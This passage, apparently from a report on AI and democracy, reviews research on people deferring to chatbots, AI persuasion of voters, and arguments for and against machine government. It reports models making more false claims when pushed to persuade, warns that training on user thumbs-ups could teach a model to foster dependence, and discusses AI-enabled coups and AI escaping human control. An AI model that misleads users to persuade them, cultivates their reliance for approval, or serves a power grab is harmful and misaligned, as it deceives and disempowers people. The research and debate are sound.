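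Chatbots may also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details on which their AI model was nearly always wrong. In some versions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined.

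| Experiment | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people who had access to AI answered more questions but got only 9% right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Some of them must have given wrong answers to questions they could have got right on their own. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it. The effect was just as strong in experiment 4, where the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. People who never open a chatbot could therefore be affected too.

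The participants had little reason to suspect a trick, though. Someone who has found chatbots good at trivia can reasonably expect a right answer about a film, and being wrong hardly matters. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people also say "I don't know" that much less when the AI is usually right, which would often be sensible.

### Does reliance weaken thinking?

These experiments lasted minutes, so they cannot show whether years of using chatbots make people worse at thinking. The studies most often cited on that question are either small or rely on self-reports.

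In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of how they used it at work. Workers who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Many said their effort had moved from finding information to checking what the AI produced.

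The survey measured how much critical thinking people believed they had done, and someone who has stopped checking may not notice. Someone who trusts the AI with a task may also do so because the task is easy and needs little thought. Lee and colleagues questioned each worker only once, so they could not tell whether anyone's thinking had changed.

A study from the MIT Media Lab the same year measured brain activity directly, but in only 54 people. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had them write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two people in each of the other groups. This is fair evidence that people engage less with a text they did not fully write, but it does not show lasting harm,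 especially since only 18 people returned for the final session, in which they switched methods.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests that lasting harm could come from habit. People who repeatedly hand problems to AI may start to open the chatbot before they have thought about a new problem. To test this properly, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and check how well they reason without help.

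In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after they introduced an AI that spots growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The doctors may have become less skilled or attentive, but the patients or the workload may also have changed. A similar decline in political judgement would be much harder to detect, because there is no agreed count of what people missed.

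### What people hand over in real conversations

People were open to AI in personal roles before today's systems existed. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of internet users in 35 countries, conducted in July and August 2023, that asked about AI in four roles. People were most willing to accept AI as a companion, then as a mental health adviser, a children's teacher and, last, a doctor. For most respondents, these questions were hypothetical.

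Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 12–19, 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models rate and summarise the conversations instead of reading them. They looked for signs that a conversation could "disempower" someone in one of three ways:

- It could leave the user with false beliefs, for example if Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory.
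- The user could leave moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user could leave personal decisions or actions to Claude, such as what to write in a break-up message.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases among them.

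The risk also varied widely by subject. About 40% of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk. The share was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for society and culture. Some users asked for verdicts on public figures and institutions and accepted them without question. Accepting such verdicts is closer to handing over political judgement than looking up a party's tax policy is.

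A few conversations showed that harm had already happened. Some people regretted sending a message that Claude wrote, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted in ways they regretted in 0.018%. They think the true rates are higher, because many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the chatbot.

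Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering them. If a company trained its model to win thumbs-ups, the model could learn to encourage people to depend on it. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither clearly rewarded nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed over that period.

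The exact percentages are uncertain. More than 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so rating a "moderate" conversation as "severe" would still count as agreement. Even a low error rate matters because severe cases are so rare. If the AI wrongly marked just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up most of the 0.076%. Two of the study's four researchers also listed Anthropic as their affiliation, although the results do not make the company look good.

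Outside researchers have since studied Claude conversations with less control from Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) reports that a Stanford University group analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and that in over half of them people handed over consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters of conversations people set the direction, and they usually adapted what Claude produced. That looks more like offloading than surrender, although people can adapt a response without checking it carefully. Someone can rewrite the opening of a legal letter, for example, without checking whether the law in it is right. The Stanford group also could not read the conversations and relied on Claude to classify them.

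### Chatbots that set out to persuade

Besides giving users the help they ask for, a chatbot can follow instructions to change their minds. Two large studies in December 2025 tested how well this works.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid.

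Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by about 8 points on average, and those told to supply facts and evidence shifted them by nearly 11. Several techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply asking the models to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which gives little support to the common fear of chatbots that exploit personal data.

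A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. The immediate effect in that experiment was about 10 points, so roughly 4 points remained. A shift of that size could change the vote of someone who moved from 48 to 52, but not of someone who moved from 20 to 24.

Training affected a chatbot's persuasiveness more than size did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model built with ten times as much computing power would be about 1.6 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, and differed in the later training OpenAI gave them, were 3.5 points apart. A company could therefore make its chatbot more persuasive through an ordinary update. People outside large companies can make models more persuasive too. When the researchers had a second model pick the most persuasive replies from a small open model that anyone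 can download, the small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9.

In the second study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points. These effects are larger than those researchers typically find for video advertisements.

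Both studies found a problem with accuracy. In the British experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, an author of both studies, as saying, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A likelier explanation is that persuasive chatbots make more claims, and a model pushed to keep producing supporting facts will start to run out of true ones. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

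*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the two studies, points out that chatbots got facts wrong more often when they supported right-wing positions. This happened even though the models in the election study had instructions to be truthful. Checking each claim would not solve the whole problem, because arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as Rand said in a press release on AIhub.

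Different comparisons may explain why these results seem to conflict with the British institute's finding that instructions to persuade made no difference to people's beliefs. The institute compared a chatbot told to persuade with an ordinary one on the same topic, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues mostly compared persuasive conversations with no conversation. An ordinary chatbot that supplies plenty of information may already change people's minds.

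The two persuasion studies support each other, but they are not independent, because Rand and Hause Lin worked on both. Still, the election study found the effect in three countries, which makes a fluke unlikely. The size of the effect in a real campaign is much less certain. Participants in the election study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, and they talked to it because researchers had asked them to. A campaign would first have to get opposing voters to spend several minutes with its chatbot, while rival campaigns tried to do the same. A more useful replication would offer people a persuasive chatbot during an election, leave them free to ignore it, and check weeks later how they had voted.

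### When relying on a chatbot makes sense

Even so, Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a better system can be the best choice, and their figures show it. In the first experiment, the AI was wrong about half the time, yet people who could use it averaged about 51% correct, compared with 45.8% for those working alone. If an AI is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, and people behave as they did in that experiment, their expected accuracy is 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) percent. This is higher than the accuracy of people working alone once *p* exceeds about 36%.

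The threshold is so low because people find these puzzles hard. An AI would have to be very reliable to be worth following on a question that most people get right by themselves. In general, an AI is worth following only if it is more accurate than whatever the person would otherwise use. For learning about a policy, the alternative is usually a search engine, and in the British experiment chatbots were about as good. For choosing a party, Dutch voters already have StemWijzer and Kieskompas, free websites that compare a voter's views with the parties' positions, and the chatbots did badly compared with them.

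Deference can also correct people's tendency to give advice too little weight. They usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, when moving halfway would make them more accurate. Persuasion can leave people better informed too. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand found that people who held a conspiracy theory believed it about 20% less after a short conversation with a chatbot, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

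Reliance also depends on whether people would notice a mistake. The participants who learned immediately whether they had solved each puzzle, and were paid for being right, rejected wrong advice twice as often as the others. People sometimes get such feedback in everyday life, for example when a recipe fails or a tax office rejects a form, but they get very little when they vote. Each Dutch voter saw only one recommendation, so none could have discovered alone that the chatbots kept naming the same two parties. The data protection authority found the pattern by testing the chatbots with many sets of views.

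Finally, the owner's interests must not bias the answer. AI companies and their executives spent heavily on the 2026 midterms, so they have a stake in who wins. If a company slanted its chatbot's answers to help its side, few users could tell.

Asking a chatbot what a bill contains can meet all three conditions, particularly if it links to the text. It is usually uncertain whether any of them are met when someone asks whom to vote for, and part of that question has no accurate answer because it depends on what the voter cares about. People also cannot rely on how sure they feel. In the film experiments, those with access to AI were far more confident than the others but about a third as likely to be right.

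## Democratic arguments for and against decisions by machine

People can ignore a chatbot's advice on rent control, but a rent control law binds even those who voted against it. Giving good advice is therefore not enough to justify letting a machine decide for everyone. Most philosophers who discuss this imagine systems far more capable than the ones governments use, and some assume that the machine governs well. Their arguments can't show whether to trust any existing system, but they help identify what people want from a government besides competence.

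### Better and more consistent decisions

The most direct case for machine government rests on results. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, builds it from three premises:

1. The first task of politics is to find a society's fundamental values, and people should judge policies by those values.
2. Governments should carry out the policies that do best by that standard.
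3. In certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic problems, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies.

Sætra provisionally concludes that AI should have the power to find and enact policies. To test this, he imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box", which takes goals and limits from people and returns policies. In rigorous tests the box beats human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it arrives at its policies. He thinks the society could reasonably use such a box, and that AI could play a similar role if people kept control of the goals and had a working backup.

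He does not claim that such an AI exists, and calls his article "null and void" until the third premise comes true. One of his examples, the AI Economist, designed taxes that raised productivity and reduced inequality, but only in a simulation.

The best reply is that tests under normal conditions are a poor guide to how a system will behave in a crisis. Sætra accepts this and points out that many models trained on normal behaviour performed poorly during the COVID-19 pandemic. His third premise is also narrower than his conclusion. An AI might be excellent at setting tax rates but poor at deciding how to treat refugees, where success is much harder to measure.

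A related argument is that machines treat similar cases the same way. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that an automated system could avoid officials' unconscious prejudices. Zarsky also suspects that some people dislike automation because human discretion favours them. But Danaher notes that programmers can build their own prejudices into a system, and consistency helps only if the rule is right. Robodebt, for example, applied the same faulty averaging to hundreds of thousands of people.

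### Rulers without interests of their own

Politicians may take bribes, reward friends or put re-election first. A machine has no family to enrich or career to protect, so it should govern more honestly if corruption comes from such personal interests.

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman lists resistance to bribery among the attractions of automated politicians, although he doubts that today's chatbots could do the job. Sætra says that a machine incapable of morality is also incapable of immorality. In his TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*, the physicist César Hidalgo calls the elected representative a bottleneck and says that anyone who captures the representative can capture democracy.

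Even if the machine has no interests, its owners and suppliers do. Sætra concedes that putting AI in power also, in a sense, puts its makers in power, and that most of them want to maximise profit. He thinks some group would have reason to object to the machine's rule as long as humans had made it.

Automation could still reduce petty corruption, because a clerk can't demand cash for a permit that software issues automatically. But someone who can secretly change the software can influence every permit in the country, rather than the single permit they might get by bribing a clerk. Automation is therefore most likely to help where outsiders can inspect the software and its records.

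### A software delegate for every citizen

Hidalgo wants to use AI to bring laws closer to what citizens want. His argument for what he calls augmented democracy runs roughly as follows:

1. Laws should reflect citizens' views on each issue.
2. Representatives do this poorly, because a voter chooses one person to decide hundreds of issues.
3. Citizens don't have the time or attention to vote on every bill themselves.
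4. Software that knew a citizen's views could predict that citizen's vote on each bill.

A parliament of software delegates could therefore follow citizens' wishes more closely than an elected one.

Good evidence supports the third premise. Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy* describes a project in Madrid that let residents help decide how to spend €30 million, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. In Chile, a website that lets citizens vote on Senate bills still drew only a few thousand votes per bill after more than a decade.

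Each citizen would train a delegate, or "digital twin", by answering questionnaires and correcting its mistakes, and could also give it data such as reading habits or purchases. The citizen would choose the prediction algorithm from an open market, and could keep the data in a personal store instead of handing it to one large platform. Hidalgo proposed only unofficial trials without legal force, and thought the technology was not ready when he wrote.

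Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo later tested the fourth premise in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), using data from 267 volunteers during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 proposals by the two main candidates. The researchers trained language models on data from half of the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from personal details such as age, education and political leaning.

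The models were right 69% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a published version, Gudiño and colleagues report that the models also did better than a rule that assumes people always want their own candidate's proposals. But a delegate with 75% accuracy would vote against its owner's wishes on one bill in four. The models were also less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for graduates. Random errors would partly cancel out in a large vote, but errors that affect one political group more could shift the result.

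These models had not learned the predicted person's own views, so the experiment tested guesses about types of people more than it tested personal delegates. A newer public platform, described in *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to Hidalgo's idea. Its agents interview their users, remember their views and then join debates for them, often without the user present. The platform had 159 agents and 140 debates when the researchers studied it.

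Agents that wrote opinions from memory produced more similar texts than agents that had interviewed the user about the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those written after interviews, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. The interview group contained only 33 opinions, and its members may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that an agent can express its language model's standard view instead of its user's.

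Lechterman raises an objection that would apply even if the predictions were perfect. People often form their views by arguing with others, and some of their initial wishes are ignorant or hateful. If a delegate accurately reports a person's opinion, that person may never have the argument that would have changed it. Hidalgo replies that votes by a "congress of avatars" could start debates. That is plausible for an unofficial trial, but a binding vote would usually end the debate for a while.

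### Help with finding agreement

Another argument gives AI the smaller role of mediator. Decisions have a stronger claim to acceptance if citizens have discussed them as equals, but the political scientist James Fishkin thinks it is hard to combine equality, mass participation and careful discussion. A citizens' assembly achieves equality and careful discussion, but for a few hundred people at most. An AI that could read thousands of opinions and find common ground might let many more people take part.

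Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built such a mediator and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in four steps:

1. Members of a small group each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
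3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice voting rule uses these predictions to select the best ones.
4. The members rank the selected drafts and criticise the winner, and the system then writes new versions for another vote.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, researchers formed 75 groups and randomly chose one person in each as a human mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44% of the time. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and better at expressing the majority view, but saw no clear difference in how well the AI's and the humans' statements included the minority.

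The 56% is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The human mediators also had no critique stage, so the comparison covered only first statements. In further experiments, groups preferred the AI's revised statement to its first one 64% to 68% of the time. Members' positions on the issue moved closer together after AI mediation, but not when people only exchanged opinions.

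Choosing a voting rule is also a political decision. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that changing the rule could give minorities more weight. Their earlier system gave majorities and minorities roughly proportional weight at first, but gave minorities too much weight after the critiques. Someone must decide which balance is fair and check that the system keeps to it.

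Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. A group may learn more from a clear disagreement than from a statement everyone can accept. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. Members of the experimental groups wrote to the system privately, so they had little chance to build such relationships.

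Statements that win broad agreement may also be hard to act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of writing a joint statement from their agents' opinions. None was best at both representing those opinions and giving policymakers specific guidance. AI judges did the scoring, and the comparison covered only ten debates, so it doesn't show how large this difficulty would be among people.

Even if the Habermas Machine worked perfectly, people would still write the opinions and vote on the result, so its success would be a reason to let such a system assist people but not to let it turn the statement it selects into law.

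### Politics has to choose goals

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt sees a basic mismatch between what AI does and what democratic politics is for. As König presents her argument, it has two premises:

1. AI finds the best way to reach goals that someone has already defined.
2. A central task of democratic politics is to decide what the goals should be, and to keep reconsidering them as people disagree about values.

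An AI system therefore cannot take over politics without leaving out this task.

Sætra replies by proposing that citizens choose the goals and AI chooses the means. Jańczuk doubts that expert rule and democracy can be combined so easily, because experts base their authority on knowledge and democracies base theirs on the people's will.

Sætra's example of traffic control shows why the division is difficult. He suggests that AI could set speed limits to keep traffic moving while minimising casualties, but no speed limit does best on both. Someone has to decide how many extra hours of travel are acceptable to prevent one death, which most voters have never considered. Leaving that figure to a computer lets it choose part of the goal, but citizens who choose the figure themselves may want to change it after seeing how the resulting speed limits affect their town.

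Hildebrandt's first premise is also weaker than it was in 2016. Language models can now suggest goals and argue for them, and Lechterman imagines an "algocrat" that forms its own judgements about justice. The better version of her argument is that citizens should choose the goals even if a machine could.

### Citizens are owed reasons they can contest

Danaher argues that algocracy threatens legitimacy, meaning a government's right to make people obey:

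1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He models this on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Even a group with better judgement needs to justify its power in terms others can understand.

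In Amazon's warehouses, an algorithm puts goods wherever there is shelf space, so a book may sit beside a saucepan, and workers rely on the computer to find anything. They know that the purpose is efficiency, but nobody could follow the calculations. Danaher thinks this is too little understanding for decisions that the state enforces. Citizens must be able to examine and dispute the factors behind a decision, though they need not read every line of code.

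Sætra replies that politicians already rely on economists whose methods they don't understand, and judge the advice by its results. This may work for a minister who can compare tax revenue from one year to the next. It does not help a woman who has lost her disability benefit, because a system that is right in 98% of cases may still be wrong in hers. To find a mistake, she needs the reason for the decision in her case.

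Volkov (2025) objects in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that Danaher moves too quickly from secrecy or complexity to illegitimacy. Volkov thinks a human government that hides its reasons does wrong because it violates duties it owes to the public. An algorithm does not seem to have such duties, so its critics need another argument. But officials still have these duties when they buy software. If a minister may not reject a claim without giving a reason, buying a system that cannot supply one should not remove that obligation.

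Better explanations could solve part of the problem. Danaher considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant that explains official systems, but points out that most people would then depend on the assistant's makers. A language model can also write a convincing explanation that does not match how the system reached its decision. An explanation is most useful to a claimant when it identifies a fact or rule that an independent appeals body can check.

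### Nobody can vote out a system

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1945 that democracy's great advantage is that citizens can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. An AI system does not stand for re-election and loses nothing when it performs badly. If people should be able to remove whoever governs them, and elections cannot remove a machine, then a machine should not govern.

Sætra's answer is to have a human council direct and supervise the machine, or to hold its producers legally liable. If the council were negligent, voters could punish the politicians who appointed it. Democracies already use a similar arrangement for central banks, whose unelected governors set interest rates.

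This is a good reply if the council can in practice change the system or switch it off. A council locked in to one supplier could not easily do either. Making producers liable can get victims compensated, but it doesn't give voters a different policy.

### People lose the practice of self-government

John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that taking part in public affairs educates citizens. They learn to consider other people's interests and to live with decisions they opposed. If people learn this mainly by doing it, and machines take over the decisions, later generations will be worse at governing themselves.

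Sætra doubts that much would be lost, because few people take an active part in politics today. He also thinks AI could make participation easier by handling technical details, so that public debate could focus on values. One of his examples is WeBuildAI, a project in which people affected by a food donation service helped design the algorithm that allocated the food. The service became more efficient, and people thought the results were fairer.

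That example supports using AI in ways that give people more to decide. But Sætra's wider plan relies on citizens to set goals and supervise the machine, and if Mill is right, they would lose the ability to do so. No country has handed over enough of its politics to machines to show whether, or how fast, this would happen.

Some philosophers think losing self-government would matter even if people kept the skills for it. Lechterman describes the view that citizens ruled by an excellent machine would feel like strangers in their own society, because its laws did not come from them. He is unsure how much weight this deserves, and suggests that many people might accept the loss in return for much less injustice.

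### What independent voters add

A group can make worse decisions when every member takes better advice. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, helps to explain how. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each has a 55% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. The chance that the majority is right is

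P = Σ C(1001, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(1001 − *k*), for *k* from 501 to 1,001.

Here *k* is the number of people who vote correctly, and C(1001, *k*) is the number of different groups of *k* people. The sum is about 99.9%. On average about 551 people are right, and random variation rarely brings the number down to 500.

Now suppose all 1,001 voters copy an adviser that is right 85% of the time. Each voter is much more reliable than before, but the majority is now wrong whenever the adviser is, so its chance of error rises from less than 0.1% to 15%.

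The damage starts well before everyone copies. In the next table, some voters copy the adviser and the rest still decide independently, with a 55% chance of being right:

| Voters who copy the adviser | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 200 | 85% |
| 1,001 | 85% |

When 200 people copy a wrong answer from the adviser, 501 of the other 801 must vote correctly for the majority to be right, but on average only about 441 do. The adviser can therefore have almost complete control of the result when one-fifth of the voters copy its answer.

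Even without AI, real voters are far from independent, because they share newspapers, parties and friends. Suppose the 1,001 voters belong to 11 equal groups, and each group votes as a block with an independent 55% chance of being right. The majority is then right only about 63% of the time, so everyone would do better to copy the adviser. The theorem also implies that a majority is less likely to be right than a single voter when voters are more often wrong than right. If 1,001 independent voters are each right 45% of the time, the majority is wrong about 99.9% of the time.

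Using several advisers would help if they made different mistakes. If three independent advisers were each right 85% of the time, and a third of the voters copied each one, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But advisers from competing AI companies may not be that independent. On the platform Habermolt, agents that users hosted elsewhere probably ran on a wider range of models than the platform's own agents, but their opinions were just as alike.

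The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer. It can help people think about whether a bridge is safe, but it cannot settle whether to fund a bridge or a school when voters agree on the facts and want different things.

### Which objections would survive a perfect system?

Suppose an AI always found the best way to reach the goals people gave it. Several of the objections would become weaker, but others would hardly change:

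| Objection | With a perfectly accurate system | With human experts and bureaucracies |
|---|---|---|
| Politics must choose goals | Remains, because the system still needs goals | Applies when experts settle questions of value as if they were technical |
| Citizens are owed reasons | Loses its use in finding errors, but remains if people deserve an explanation anyway | Applies, though people can question an official directly |
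| Nobody can vote it out | No longer needed to correct errors, but remains if citizens have a right to choose who governs | Applies to judges and central bankers, whom elected politicians usually appoint |
| People lose the practice of self-government | Remains, and could grow as people see less reason to take part | Applies whenever officials decide without involving the public |
| Copying removes independent judgement | Disappears for questions with a correct answer | Applies when experts share the same training or sources |

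The last column is a warning against comparing a flawed machine with an ideal democracy. Some bureaucracies already give reasons nobody can understand, and some experts never face the public. But Danaher argues that existing faults don't justify making them worse. Human institutions also get some protection from having many officials, who can disagree with one another, refuse an order or tell a journalist, whereas copies of one model will usually share the same blind spots.

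Lechterman goes further and imagines an algocrat that is also right about justice and the common good. Anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to accept the machine's rule. Some philosophers defend democracy because it treats citizens as equals, but Lechterman thinks even this defence might fail, since a machine that belonged to no social class would not place one group of citizens above another. This argument works only if no owner or official controls the machine. People could still object that they should make their own laws, and the strength of that objection would depend on how much they valued making them compared with getting better laws.

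People would also need to know that the system was perfect. They could check its decisions about welfare benefits against thousands of cases a week, but not its decisions about whether to go to war or leave a currency union, because a country may face such a choice once in a generation and never learn what would have happened otherwise.

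## How these ties and this reliance could concentrate power

A government that replaced its soldiers and officials with AI systems would no longer have to worry about people refusing its orders, a worry that has always limited rulers. A president who wants to jail opponents needs police to arrest them, guards to hold them and clerks to do the paperwork, and any of these people can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Courts and parliaments depend on the same people, because a ruling or a vote changes little until officials act on it.

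For example, on the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within about three hours, 190 members had entered the building and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. The court said parliament could act so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

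### The arithmetic of refusal

Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A government that badly harms its soldiers' families risks a coup, or an army that stands aside during an uprising. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

According to *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), American officials have several reasons to resist an unlawful order. The law protects their jobs if they refuse to break it, a later administration might prosecute them if they obey, and they have moral and political commitments of their own. An AI system has no career to protect and no fear of prison. Unless the law requires otherwise, its makers will probably train it to obey the people it works for.

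If an order needs *n* people, and each refuses with probability *p* regardless of what the others do, the chance that all of them comply is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls as *n* grows.

| People the order needs | Each refuses with probability 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |

If each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing an order, a ruler who needs 1,000 people gets full compliance about once in 23,000 attempts, while a ruler who needs only ten gets it about nine times in ten. AI has already reduced staffing on this scale in some kinds of work. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) says that 20 analysts using the Pentagon's Project Maven can do work that used to take 2,000. Nobody gave those analysts an unlawful order, but a ruler who did would have far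 fewer people to persuade.

The formula assumes that people decide independently, which they rarely do. If the 1,000 people belong to ten units, and everyone in a unit follows its commander, the chance of full compliance goes back up to 90%. Refusal can also spread, since soldiers who see a comrade walk away may find it easier to refuse. A ruler who needs only ten people can pick the ten most loyal, so 90% is probably too low for a small group.

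A single refusal may not stop an order. Suppose 1,000 people must carry it out, each has an independent 1% chance of refusing, and it fails only if at least 20 refuse. On average about ten will, and the order succeeds 99.7% of the time. The chance that at least one person refuses therefore matters more for exposing a secret plan, which one person with documents can do, than for halting a battalion, which can act without one soldier.

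If 1,000 copies of an AI model receive the same order in the same circumstances, they will usually all give the same answer, making them even more uniform than people who follow one commander. This could make AI a stronger check than human officials if its developer had trained it to refuse unlawful orders and nobody could remove that training. But then whoever decides how to train the model holds the power to refuse. In the Pentagon dispute, for example, a company's executives refused before any soldier had received an order.

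Officials sometimes refuse orders they should obey. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock, despite a federal court's order to admit them. Officials who obeyed the court would have served those students better. Losing the ability to refuse is still dangerous, because a ruler could then get unlawful orders carried out as easily as lawful ones.

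A government could also lose this check while keeping all its staff. Officials who approve nearly everything a system recommends may never notice that a particular recommendation is unlawful. If each official's chance of refusing fell from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that all 1,000 would comply would rise from 0.004% to 37%.

### An elected leader who escapes the checks

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy, because they would no longer need many people's cooperation. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats a takeover by the people who control advanced AI as a separate danger from AI that escapes human control. Making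 AI reliably obedient would help with the second danger but could make the first worse.

Davidson and his co-authors emphasise the risk that a head of state could gain what they call singular loyalty, where military and government AI systems might obey one leader instead of the law or the institution they serve. A president could bring this about without a secret plot, by saying that wartime systems must follow the chain of command without hesitation, which many people would find reasonable. Their most serious scenarios require AI that can fully replace soldiers and officials, which no country has yet.

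Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, thinks a president could gain much of this power with existing technology. He remembers the federal bureaucracy as very hard to govern because it has millions of employees and scattered information. DiNapoli (2026), in a response, quotes Rozenshtein's view that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". If so, better tools could expand a president's power without a change in the law.

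One of Rozenshtein's concerns is emergency powers. Courts have usually deferred to presidents during emergencies, which used to be temporary. Frequent AI-assisted attacks on power grids and banks could justify one emergency after another, and the surveillance built for each might remain in use afterwards. More than 40 national emergencies were already in force when he spoke in October 2025.

But courts do not always defer. One of his examples was President Trump's use of an emergency law to impose tariffs, and the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law does not authorise them.

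Another concern is enforcement. Legislators often set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors will ignore minor violations, since no agency can pursue them all. Rozenshtein imagines a system that finds every person who has overstayed a visa and starts a case against each one. This overstates what software can do by itself, because a government would still need officers, judges and places to hold people before deporting them. A more realistic danger may be selective enforcement. If a system can find a minor offence in almost anyone's tax return or business records, a leader can have officials pursue only opponents, and each case will look lawful.

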